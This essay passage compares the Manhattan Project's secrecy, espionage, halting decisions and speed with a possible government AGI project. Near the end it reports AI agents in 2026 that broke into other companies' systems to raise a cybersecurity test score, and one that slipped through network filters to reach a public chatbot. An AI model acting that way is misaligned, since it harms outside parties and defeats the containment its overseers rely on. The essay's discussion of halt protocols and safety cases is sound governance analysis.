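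Its agents took undercover jobs in laboratories and plants. Others followed suspects while posing as hotel clerks, painters or gamblers. Agents also guarded the leading scientists, and an Army investigator suggested using Oppenheimer's bodyguards to monitor him. The agents investigated every unexplained breakdown but never traced one to enemy sabotage.

The district's staff also checked about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for leaks. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy or certain elements, including uranium and plutonium. The request was voluntary, and it mostly worked. Late that year, the head of Tennessee's draft service let slip that the Oak Ridge works was producing a weapon that might end the war. The Office of Censorship got the newspapers to withdraw the story before it spread far.

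### What secrecy made easier

Gosling calls the secrecy "a blessing in disguise" because it let the project's leaders make decisions with little regard for normal peacetime politics. As long as the White House supported him, Groves could put hundreds of millions of dollars into unproven processes without defending each one in public. When he had to shut down the first electromagnetic track in December 1943, no newspaper asked why the government was building more.

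Secrecy helped the project move quickly, but it did so by excluding people, including most of Congress, who might have had good reasons to object. People were also more willing to accept official silence during the war, so the same secrecy rules would probably give a peacetime project less freedom.

It is harder to say what secrecy achieved against Germany. In early 1944 the Military Policy Committee reported that nobody had discovered any Axis spying on the project, only "suspicious indications", and no evidence turned up later in the war. Either the security was very good or the Germans never made a serious attempt.

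### The cost to the work

Groves thought compartmentalization made people more efficient by keeping them to their own tasks, but many of the scientists thought it made them less efficient. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, comparing the policy to doing a very hard job with "three hands tied behind your back". James Franck, a physicist at Chicago, conceded after the war that the Army had been right to insist on secrecy, but said it had wasted talent and precious time.

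Leo Szilard told Congress that without compartmentalization the project could have had uranium-235 for bombs eighteen months earlier. That estimate is probably too high, since the worst delays at Oak Ridge came from problems with magnets, welds and barriers. Thermal diffusion is better evidence for his argument. Because Roosevelt had instructed that the Navy be kept out of the project, Groves knew little about the process, which his plants badly needed by 1944.

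Feynman described taking over a group of enlisted technicians who used IBM punched-card machines to calculate how much energy a bomb would release. Nobody had told them what the numbers meant, and they had finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them, they began working at night and inventing better methods. They finished nine problems in the next three months, nine times their earlier rate.

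Knowing the purpose was probably not the only cause. The group's previous leader had stopped supervising it, and the technicians worked out how to run two or three problems through the machines at once. But Feynman thinks they made improvements like this because they finally understood the job.

### The danger at Oak Ridge

The most serious harm from secrecy in Feynman's account was to safety. Emilio Segrè, who worked at Los Alamos, wanted to visit Oak Ridge because its staff kept making mistakes in measuring uranium-235. The Army objected that information from Los Alamos should stay there. Segrè eventually went and saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium dissolved in water. He asked whether they would handle enriched uranium the same way. They said they would, and had no idea that it could be dangerous.

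The officers in charge knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, and were confident that the plant would never hold that much. They did not know that uranium-235 dissolved in water can start a chain reaction with less than a tenth of that amount, or perhaps a hundredth, because water slows neutrons down and slow neutrons are much better at splitting it. Feynman says the plant would have blown up, but a burst of radiation that killed the people nearby is more likely than anything like a bomb explosion.

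Scientists at Los Alamos calculated how much material could safely be in one place, and Feynman went to inspect the plant. He found more hazards than Segrè had, including boxes stacked on both sides of the same wall, where each stack might have been safe without the other. The remedies were simple: add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions, and keep the boxes further apart.

A colonel wanted Feynman to give the staff these rules without explaining the physics. Feynman answered that people could not follow the rules reliably unless they understood them. Using a line Oppenheimer had given him, he added that Los Alamos could not otherwise accept responsibility for the plant's safety. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. The engineers then set up groups to do their own calculations and redesigned the plant.

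Feynman, who liked a good story, told this one some thirty years later, so the dialogue may not be exact. But he describes a general problem with "need to know", which works only if somebody can tell what each person needs to know. The plant's staff knew too little to ask about neutrons, and the officers who decided what to tell them did not know the answer. A secret AI project could make the same mistake if it didn't tell the people who ran or tested a model about its dangerous abilities.

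### The spies who did need to know

Counterintelligence agents had some success against Soviet spying. In early 1943 they found that employees of the Berkeley laboratory were passing information to the Soviet consulate through members of the Communist Party. The laboratory dismissed the suspects, and the Army drafted some of them into harmless posts where it could watch them. In April 1944 the FBI identified a Soviet agent who had contacted several people at the Chicago laboratory.

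The spying at Los Alamos was discovered only in the late summer of 1945, after the war. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who came with the British team, worked on implosion. He had begun spying while he lived in Britain, according to the Los Alamos National Laboratory. The National Counterintelligence Center dates his first disclosures to June 1945, which is years too late. It also leaves out Theodore Hall, a physicist who was 19 when he decided to help the Soviet Union. A third spy, David Greenglass, was an Army machinist. Jill Gibson, a writer at the laboratory, adds a fourth, the Army technician Oscar Seborer, whose spying became public only in 2019.

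On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb similar to Fat Man. Spies had told Soviet physicists which design to build and that it worked. Gibson writes that the spies "enabled" the test, which may be too strong, because the Soviet Union had capable physicists and had to build its own reactors.

Stricter compartmentalization would not have stopped Fuchs, because he needed to understand implosion to work on it, and his colleagues trusted him. A ban on foreigners would not have kept out all the spies either, since Hall, Greenglass and Seborer were Americans. The Nuclear Museum's *Espionage* (2014) notes that Groves's security was originally meant to keep the bomb from Germany and Japan, but an ally, the Soviet Union, infiltrated the project.

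### What an AI project could hide

An AI project would have two kinds of secret worth a great deal of protection: its model weights and its training methods. The weights are easy to carry. A model with a trillion of them, stored at two bytes each, takes up:

1 trillion × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes

After Klaus Fuchs described the bomb to the Soviet Union, it still needed years to make plutonium. The weights of an advanced AI model fit on a portable drive, and someone who stole them would need only enough suitable chips to run the model.

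A model's weights are easier to compartmentalize than a bomb design. Thousands of people can use a model over a network without being able to copy it, so a project could keep the weights on a few guarded machines. Training methods are harder to protect because researchers have to understand them. Some can be explained in a conversation, and researchers who change jobs still know them. A thief who got only the weights would have a model that slowly went out of date, but could improve it if they also had the methods.

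In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman doubt that any government could fully protect either. People can leak secrets by mistake, for bribes, under threat or, like Hall, out of conviction. Cutting the computers off from outside networks and watching the staff closely would help, but might drive away the best researchers. Putting everything in one secure place would make it easier to destroy in a single attack.

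It is already public knowledge that companies are trying to build AGI and that a congressional commission has recommended that the government do so. The basic methods of training large neural networks are also published. If researchers suddenly stopped publishing, that would be a clue too. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from American journals and warned Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

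Data centers are the hardest part of an AI project to conceal. Groves could hide the purpose of Oak Ridge because no enemy could photograph it and editors agreed not to write about it. Satellite images would now reveal a site of that size during construction. Foreign analysts could also track the project's electricity use and its orders for chips, transformers and cooling equipment. A government couldn't hide the existence of a large data center, though it might disguise what it was training there.

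### The cryptography request

A case reported in December 2026 shows how secrecy over AI research can work. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic several weeks earlier to pause their research on cryptography. The agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it (Faisal 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

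VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that in the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work. The secret held for months, though VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had paused the work.

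On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and the companies had promptly told the government. They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They did not mention a request to pause or announce a pause. They argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses.

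The companies have an interest in that argument because they want to continue the research, but the facts partly support it. If two laboratories found weaknesses independently within months, a third may well do so too. Secrecy would then only delay discovery, but the delay would still be useful because organizations need time to switch to newer encryption that does not share the flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect to finish switching until the first half of 2027.

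The case differs most from the bomb in what the public can do. People could do nothing about the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb, so Groves lost little by keeping it secret. But people who rely on weak encryption have to replace it, and they won't unless someone warns them. A rival who hears the warning also learns that there is something to find. The government and the companies chose to disclose that weaknesses existed but keep the methods secret, which seems a sensible compromise.

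Another part of VandeHei's report describes something closer to the wartime project. He writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and approves of how officials handled the encryption problem. The secrecy gives officials some of the freedom from politics that Groves had, but outsiders cannot tell whether they are using it well.

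### Would rivals attack a project they could see?

Other governments may try to stop an AI project that they can see but not control. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that this would happen to an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They expect China to notice a large compound in the desert and worry that the Americans might lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and use it to dominate China. Because either outcome would threaten China's survival, they argue, China would try to stop the project before it was finished.

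*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a standoff it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each state holds back from a bid for dominance because its rivals would sabotage it. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers hold back because each could destroy the other. Rivals could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often. If that did not work, they could openly launch cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or power supply, and finally use missiles. Burying the data centers would take three to five times as long as building normal ones, and saboteurs could strike during construction.

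Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion by accepting the racers' assumptions that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, an American project would threaten to make Chinese and Russian nuclear weapons useless, and those countries would have reason to risk a limited attack. Better security would not solve the problem. Rivals whose spies get in can keep up by stealing the results, as the Soviet Union did, but shutting the spies out may convince those rivals that force is the only option left.

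*Against racing to AGI* (2025) favors deterrence over racing but identifies the same weakness in MAIM: projects might become very hard to sabotage through cyberattacks or insiders. Deterrence would then depend on threatening missile strikes, which is much more dangerous. The secrecy that protected the weights would therefore remove the milder ways of stopping a project.

The nuclear record gives MAIM mixed support. Hendrycks and his coauthors mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, but it did not do so, even though China had no bomb until 1964. Their example of successful sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged the enrichment plant of Iran, which had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. States have been willing to sabotage weaker countries, but attacking American data centers would be far riskier. China would also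 have to decide which training run was the dangerous one, without a signal as clear as a missile launch.

### The reply that rivals are already racing

Supporters of a national AGI project answer that the race has already begun, so American restraint would only let China win. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves write that several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" are under way. These projects' data centers are visible from space, and no government is publicly known to have attacked one to prevent superintelligence. Either rivals do not yet find the projects threatening enough, or MAIM is weaker than Hendrycks and colleagues think. Covert sabotage could also look like an ordinary failed training run, so the theory is hard to test.

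Katzke and Futerman accept that a government might rationally race if it expected its rival to. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. A government that cared only about its own survival would go ahead. They answer that the two countries face a "trust dilemma", in which both prefer mutual restraint and race only because they fear the other will.

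They illustrate it with points. Each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the probability that the other side holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better when:

10*p* > 1 + *p*, or *p* > 1/9 ≈ 11 percent

With these numbers, a little trust is enough. But the result depends heavily on the value of racing alone. If that were 9 instead of 2, a government would need to be more than 50 percent confident in its rival. If it were more than 10, racing would always look better, which is roughly what advocates of a national project believe. Katzke and Futerman put the value low because the winner might face a war, lose control of the AI, or see a few people use it to take over at home. So the disagreement is mainly about what winning would be like,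 which game theory cannot determine.

Another problem with the reply is that some kinds of racing are more provocative than others. A government that merges the leading companies, pools their chips and announces that it wants military dominance looks more provocative than a company that trains a model to sell. American restraint would not stop Chinese companies, but a state project could still make the rivalry more dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's cutting-edge chips, more likely to end in war.

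Conant's fear of a German lead was mistaken, because Germany never even got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. Secrecy on both sides made that mistake hard to correct. To avoid repeating it, the United States and China would have to show each other the size and purpose of their projects while keeping their model weights and methods secret. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect a site and report only whether it complied with agreed limits, so that no human inspector would see its secrets. Both governments would first have to trust the inspecting AI, which may be as difficult as trusting each other.

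## Could the project slow down or stop, and would a government AI project?

The Manhattan Project stopped parts of its work fairly easily. It dropped the centrifuge in 1942 and the plutonium gun in 1944, once it was clear that neither would work in time. Its leaders also had two possible reasons to stop the whole project. In 1942 a physicist worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and Oppenheimer had the danger checked straight away. Late in 1944 American investigators found that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb, but the project continued almost unchanged.

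### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer gathered a few theorists at Berkeley, and they began discussing a hydrogen bomb, in which a fission explosion heats a form of hydrogen until its nuclei fuse and release much more energy. Edward Teller noticed that a fission bomb or a hydrogen bomb would be hotter than anything ever seen on earth, and wondered whether nitrogen nuclei in the air might fuse too. If they gave off enough heat to make the nitrogen around them fuse, the reaction could spread across the planet.

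Some of the group did not take this seriously, but Oppenheimer did and told Arthur Compton, according to the philosopher Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). Compton later called it "the ultimate catastrophe" and wrote that accepting slavery under the Nazis would be better than risking it. Further calculations soon convinced the theorists, including Teller, that Teller's initial assumptions had been much too pessimistic.

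The calculation compared the energy that very hot air would gain from nitrogen fusion with the energy it would lose through radiation from its electrons. This radiation escapes because the surrounding air is almost transparent to it. The reaction can keep going only if the gain is larger than the loss.

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a Los Alamos report dated 1946, a year after the first test. They deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei fused every time they hit each other hard enough. Even so, the losses were always larger than the gains. At the worst temperature, more than 100 billion degrees, they were 1.6 times as large.

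The amount of air that would have to get that hot was a better protection than that margin, which sounds thin when the whole world is at stake. Fusion sends out fast helium nuclei that travel about 57 meters through air, so a smaller hot region would lose too much energy through its edges. Heating a ball of air with that radius would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tons of uranium or plutonium, compared with the roughly one kilogram that fissioned at Trinity.

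The three physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. They still called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support, and they could not quite rule out some less simple kind of burning.

Three years before the Trinity test, the physicists had looked into whether a bomb could set the atmosphere on fire. People who use this story as a warning about AI sometimes say that the physicists tested the bomb without knowing whether it would destroy the world, which is unfair to them. Fermi did offer to take bets on the question the evening before the test, according to *Planet in Peril* (2022), but he was trying to lighten the mood. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton would have stopped the project if the odds had been worse than about three in a million. That number is hard to interpret,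 because the calculation compared energies and did not produce any odds.

Ord objects mainly to who did the checking. The scientists wanted the bomb for their country, which could have biased them, and secrecy ruled out outside review. He suggests the project could at least have asked one team to make the strongest case against going ahead and another to repeat the analysis independently.

He also points to the Castle Bravo test of 1954, when a hydrogen bomb that Los Alamos expected to release as much energy as five million tons of TNT released three times that. The designers had assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing, but it contributed more than the other. A threefold error could have wiped out the margin of 1.6, but it would barely have mattered to the shortage of energy, which was a factor of about a million. Castle Bravo is better evidence for a different worry,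 that scientists can overlook a reaction altogether. A second team would have been an easy precaution against that.

Halting the American project would not have removed the danger, because if Teller had been right, a German bomb would also have ignited the atmosphere. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not give him a final answer on whether a chain reaction would stay under control.

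### Accidents

More ordinary dangers killed people but did not slow the project much. In September 1944 an explosion at the Navy's thermal diffusion plant in Philadelphia killed two men, but the Army kept building its much larger copy at Oak Ridge.

Two physicists at Los Alamos died in accidents after the war, while the Army still ran the laboratory. In August 1945 Harry Daghlian dropped a heavy brick onto an experiment with a plutonium core. The brick reflected neutrons back into the plutonium and briefly started a chain reaction. Nine months later Louis Slotin was lowering a metal shell over the same core when his screwdriver slipped, briefly starting another chain reaction. After Slotin's death the laboratory did such experiments by remote control instead of by hand.

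The project was less careful with people who did not know about the risks. The Army did not warn the ranchers near the Trinity site before the test. From April 1945 to 1947, doctors working for the project and its successor injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to study how the body retains it, almost always without their informed consent.

### The rival without a bomb

Many of the scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had argued that there was no effective shelter from such a weapon, so the best reply was to threaten to use one too. That was a reason to build a bomb even for people who never wanted to drop it, but only if Germany had one or was likely to get one.

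In June 1942, the month Roosevelt gave the American project to the Army, German officials decided against a crash program of their own. The Americans did not know this, so an intelligence unit code-named Alsos followed the Allied armies through Europe to find out. In November 1944 its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, read papers that a leading German physicist had left in Strasbourg, which showed that the Germans were still trying to get a reactor to work. Groves reasonably wanted more proof, since papers can be planted. By late April 1945 Alsos had found the last German experimental reactor in a cave, leaving little doubt about how far the Germans had got.

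Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, had joined the project to deter Hitler, and he left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 after hearing that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. He also remembered Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. Security officers suspected Rotblat of planning to pass secrets to the Soviets and let him go on condition that he did not discuss his reasons with his colleagues. He told his colleagues that he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience, but because he could not discuss those reasons, his departure did not start an argument.

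Rotblat wrote in 1985 that curiosity was the most common reason for staying among the colleagues he talked to. They wanted to see whether the bomb would work and thought the debate about using it could wait until after the test. Others believed it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and a few feared for their careers. His explanation is probably a little harsh on people who still had friends and relatives fighting in the Pacific. Ord quotes Albert Einstein, who told Newsweek in 1947 that he would have "done nothing" if he had known the Germans would fail to build a bomb.

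### Advice that nobody had to answer

Scientists had few ways to raise such questions. When Vannevar Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt in October 1941, the president reserved policy for a small group of senior officials. Bush then told the scientists to help make the bomb and leave policy alone. Ord considers this a large mistake, because the scientists were thinking harder about the long-term consequences than the politicians were. He thinks the government should have commissioned written advice from them, with no obligation to follow it.

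The Danish physicist Niels Bohr got the furthest. In 1944 he argued that the Allies should tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, to avoid an arms race. Ord writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt and that Churchill then blocked the idea. But Roosevelt may only have been polite, since he and Churchill signed a note that September rejecting the idea.

In a report dated 11 June 1945, a committee at the Chicago laboratory under James Franck recommended demonstrating the bomb to other countries in an uninhabited place before any use against Japan. The committee argued that if America used the bomb in a surprise attack, it would lose the trust it needed for any later agreement to control such weapons. But the Interim Committee, the officials advising on the bomb's use, had already recommended on 1 June that it be used without warning. Franck failed to see Stimson in Washington, and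 there is no good evidence that Stimson ever read the report.

The Interim Committee asked four scientists, Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton, to look for a demonstration that would make Japan surrender. All four had spent years building the bomb. They reported that they could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

On 17 July, the day after Trinity, Leo Szilard and 69 others signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had heard the full terms of surrender and refused them. They also asked him to consider the danger of an arms race, but the petition never reached him.

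Not everyone agreed with Szilard, even in Chicago. In a poll of 150 scientists there that month, 46 percent wanted a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender, 26 percent preferred a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, and 15 percent wanted whatever use was most effective. Only 2 percent wanted to keep the bomb secret and not use it in the war.

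### Why the work went on

By February 1945 the project had spent nearly two-thirds of what it would spend by the end of the year. Some of the momentum this created was rational. The factories existed, so each further bomb was cheap compared with the first. The war with Japan was still going on, and an invasion looked likely to kill enormous numbers of people on both sides. Ord regards avoiding those deaths as the main reason for using the bomb.

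A worse reason was the need to justify the money already spent. Szilard recalled that James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told him Congress would want to know what it had got for $2 billion. Ord calls this a terrible reason. Using the bomb could not recover the money, so he sees a sunk cost fallacy, vanity or, at best, an attempt to win votes by bombing civilians. The political motive is the easiest to understand, because Congress had never had a chance to approve the bomb openly and the officials responsible could expect hard questions if the project produced nothing.

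Los Alamos sped up after Germany surrendered in May. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that he did not think the staff had ever "worked harder at the speedup" than it did then. Truman had become president only on 12 April, three months before the bomb was tested, and his advisers were discussing how to use it. The few members of Congress who knew about the bomb had no access to Alsos's findings.

The original reason for the project had disappeared, and nobody had the job of asking whether the remaining reasons were good enough to continue, although continuing may well have been the right decision.

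### The safety case for one AI project

Some people think a government AI project could stop more easily than competing companies can. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how a company that slows down alone falls behind the others.

Suppose that four companies see the same warning sign and each has an 80 percent chance of halting. If they decide independently, the chance that all four halt is:

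0.8⁴ ≈ 41 percent

A single project that was equally cautious would halt 80 percent of the time. It might also protect its model weights better from theft, which matters because a government cannot pause a model that someone else has copied.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea, but discusses how to make one safer. She thinks the project's main advantage is that it could set a single list of dangerous capabilities at which work must stop, without the risk that a less careful American competitor would carry on. She notes that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was getting ahead.

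Under her plan, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run through one designated person. That person would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever called the halt might have to justify it within the hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and finally from an expert board. The president could also order a halt.

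Going ahead would be harder. The board would have to accept a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step was safe. This would take a supermajority vote at several points:

- before the main training run starts
- after it ends, before further training refines the model
- before staff use the model for their own work
- before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power

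This would have helped with some of the wartime problems. Teller's question would have gone to people who were not building the bomb. Rotblat could have used a dissent channel modeled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a panel of three, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, has to resolve a technical complaint. A representative could argue the case so that the employee could stay anonymous. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants a division that tracks rival countries' progress, much as Alsos did. In 1944 that information went to Groves, whose job was to finish the bomb, but it would be more useful to a board that could stop the work.

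A saboteur could keep halting the project by claiming to be worried about safety. Requiring senior approval for any halt longer than about an hour should limit the damage. A more serious problem, which Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges, is that nobody may know how to write a convincing safety case for a model much more capable than today's. If so, the rule would cause long pauses, and a government that had started the project to beat China would be tempted to change the rule.

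### Would it use the switch?

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, agree that a halt would be simpler to coordinate among fewer developers. A national project could even switch to building the technology needed to enforce an international halt. They still think it would be too dangerous to start one. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI smarter than people, and rate four possible futures by how much of each risk they involve:

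| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internationally coordinated halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private companies, lightly regulated | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These ratings are judgments, and Barnett and Scher expect near-term superintelligence to escape human control by default. Someone less pessimistic would change several entries. Barnett and Scher see no improvement in the risk of losing control when a national project replaces the companies. They argue that a race leaves little time to notice problems, and that if some of those problems take decades to solve, the project will solve only the easy ones. They also observe that the people in charge might have to give up power to stop.

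That last point is a problem for any plan that relies on one careful decision-maker. Gibbons wants the government to have more time to deal with threats from advanced AI, but her warning about concentrated power applies here too. Members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's power to order the first use of nuclear weapons, and in some other nuclear-armed countries more than one person must agree. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan partly meets this concern, because one person could stop the AI project but could not push it forward alone. The plan would work only as long as the president respected the board, so she wants Congress to give the board legal authority.

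Secrecy would make it harder to tell whether anyone was following the rules. A 2021 study by Zaidi and Dafoe of early proposals for controlling nuclear weapons, cited by Hatz, argues that secrecy can also severely damage an organization's ability to deliberate. AI researchers can now object in public. In 2026 many signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration in AI to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". Szilard had to send his petition through official channels because the bomb was secret, and researchers on a classified AI project would be in much the same position.

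Leopold Aschenbrenner hoped that a government with a clear lead would use some of it to improve safety. In early 1945 the United States was several years ahead of every other country, and it worked faster. This is only one case, and an unusual one because of the war with Japan. Still, it counts against the hope that a lead will make a project careful, especially if Congress has told the project to race, as the US-China commission proposed.

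A government could also impose a halt without merging the companies. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that domestic regulation might be a good place to start, with rules on when companies can develop AI above a given level of capability. The rules would apply to every American company at once, which is the main safety advantage of a merger, and outsiders and competitors could still complain.

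### The companies' own pauses

In 2026 AI companies held back their main work because it might be dangerous, which the Manhattan Project never did. That summer an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of two other companies while trying to raise its score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release. Its largest planned run of that kind stayed on hold for longer while staff did smaller experiments, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Under new rules that Fortune (2026) reported in August, staff had to pause the run if they could not show within 30 minutes that a safety alert was false. OpenAI, a private company, had adopted something close to what Hastings-Woodhouse recommended for a government project.

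It did not prevent another incident. On 20 September an agent meant to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. The safety case was wrong, but the company could use it to identify which assumption had failed.

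Anthropic argued in August that its safeguards were good enough to make a pause unnecessary, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. But by November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had announced a delay to the company's next model in an essay that followed up his September call for a slowdown, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The main training run would start at least six weeks late, in January. Amodei, as quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), says the company wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment, meaning that the model reliably does what its developers intend. No incident had forced the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely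 more than a few months apart.

A six-week delay may be substantial for Anthropic, but it does not require competitors to wait. If they carry on, the delay affects Anthropic's place in the race more than it affects when dangerous AI arrives.

These pauses weaken the claim that only a government project could stop, but they also show why people want one. Each company decided on its own when to pause and when it was safe to start again. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions. Anthropic had said in June that a pause would hold only if the leading labs all joined and could prove they had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. A single American project would solve the problem of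 getting the leading American labs to join, but it would make a pause harder to prove abroad, because China would have to trust a secret government program's word that it had stopped.

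## Did the organization cause the speed, or did the problem suit it?

People who want to copy the Manhattan Project mostly want its speed. That speed may have come from Groves's authority, the money and the parallel plants, or from working on a problem that physicists had largely defined before he arrived. Other countries worked on the same problem in the same decade, so comparing the national programs is the obvious way to separate the two explanations.

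### Five countries, one problem

| Country | Resources | Organization | Information | Bombing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About $2 billion | One general with the president's backing | The British report and many refugee physicists | None |
| Germany | About 10 million marks | A small research program that the Army gave up in 1942 | No worked-out idea of a bomb | Increasingly heavy |
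| Britain | Too little steel and skilled labor for a pilot plant | A small government directorate | Ahead of the Americans in 1941 | Within reach of German bombers |
| Japan | Under $80,000 for the Navy's project at the start | Separate Army and Navy projects | Knew a bomb was possible in theory | Destroyed enrichment equipment in April 1945 |
| Soviet Union from August 1945 | A top-priority industrial program | One committee under the police chief, Lavrentii Beria | A design from spies, and proof that it worked | None, but the war had devastated the country |

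Germany is the best-known comparison, partly because the Manhattan Project's publicists played up a race with the Germans after Hiroshima, as Wellerstein explains in *Bad history meets bad journalism* (2015). Germany spent very little on its uranium research. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, calculate that two billion marks weighed about as heavily on the German economy as two billion dollars did on the American one. On that basis, the German effort was about one two-hundredth the size of the Manhattan Project, which spent nearly as much on electricity for its Y-12 enrichment plant as Germany spent on the whole effort.

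A government can organize a huge, urgent project and still choose the wrong weapon. Germany ran a crash program of about the Manhattan Project's size, but for the V-2 rocket. Albert Speer started it in 1942, after deciding that an atomic bomb was hopeless. The program had money, priority and about 60,000 forced laborers and concentration camp inmates, a third of whom died. It produced more than 600 rockets a month, but the rockets did little to change the war.

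Popp and his coauthors think Germany could not have built a uranium bomb. Electricity was probably not the main obstacle. By the end of the war, Oak Ridge was using about 2.7 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which was nearly 1 percent of American power and equal to only about 3 percent of what Germany generated in 1943. Cost was a bigger problem, and so were Allied bombers, which could hardly have missed a site that large. Germany might have built a few plutonium bombs if it had begun an all-out effort by the middle of 1940, but the chances were very low.

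Historians disagree about what held Germany back. The historian Mark Walker considers the two countries' projects comparable until the summer of 1942. After that, the Americans invested in factories, while the war made research in Germany difficult and sometimes impossible. Popp and colleagues agree that reactor experiments in Leipzig and Chicago reached a similar stage around that time, though Chicago used 32 tons of graphite and Leipzig had only 140 kilograms of heavy water. But they argue that a German bomb project never started, because no German physicist had worked out how a bomb would function and nobody in authority had asked for such a study. Frisch and Peierls apparently completed such a study in Britain in a few days.

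Walker attributes the different outcomes in Germany and the United States to industry and bombing. If Popp and his coauthors are right, Germany was never really competing to build a bomb, so its failure is weak evidence about how to run a bomb project. Neither account isolates the effect of Groves's methods.

Britain is a better test because its scientists had the crucial information first. In 1941 they were far enough ahead that Churchill responded coolly when Roosevelt suggested working together, according to the Nuclear Museum. But Britain's economy could not spare the labor and materials to build a bomb. A year later it had neither the steel nor the skilled workers for even a pilot enrichment plant, according to Andrew Brown's history of British-American nuclear cooperation. The minister in charge, Sir John Anderson, told Churchill that building the production plants in wartime was out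 of the question.

Japan lacked nearly everything it needed to build a bomb, so it is hard to say which shortage mattered most. The Nuclear Museum's *Japanese Atomic Bomb Project* (2016) ranks low priority and the lack of uranium above the bombing as reasons the project failed. The Army and Navy disliked each other and worked separately for most of the war. An officer once asked the physicist Yoshio Nishina why Japan should not use 10 kilograms of ordinary explosive instead of 10 kilograms of uranium, and Nishina told him this was nonsense.

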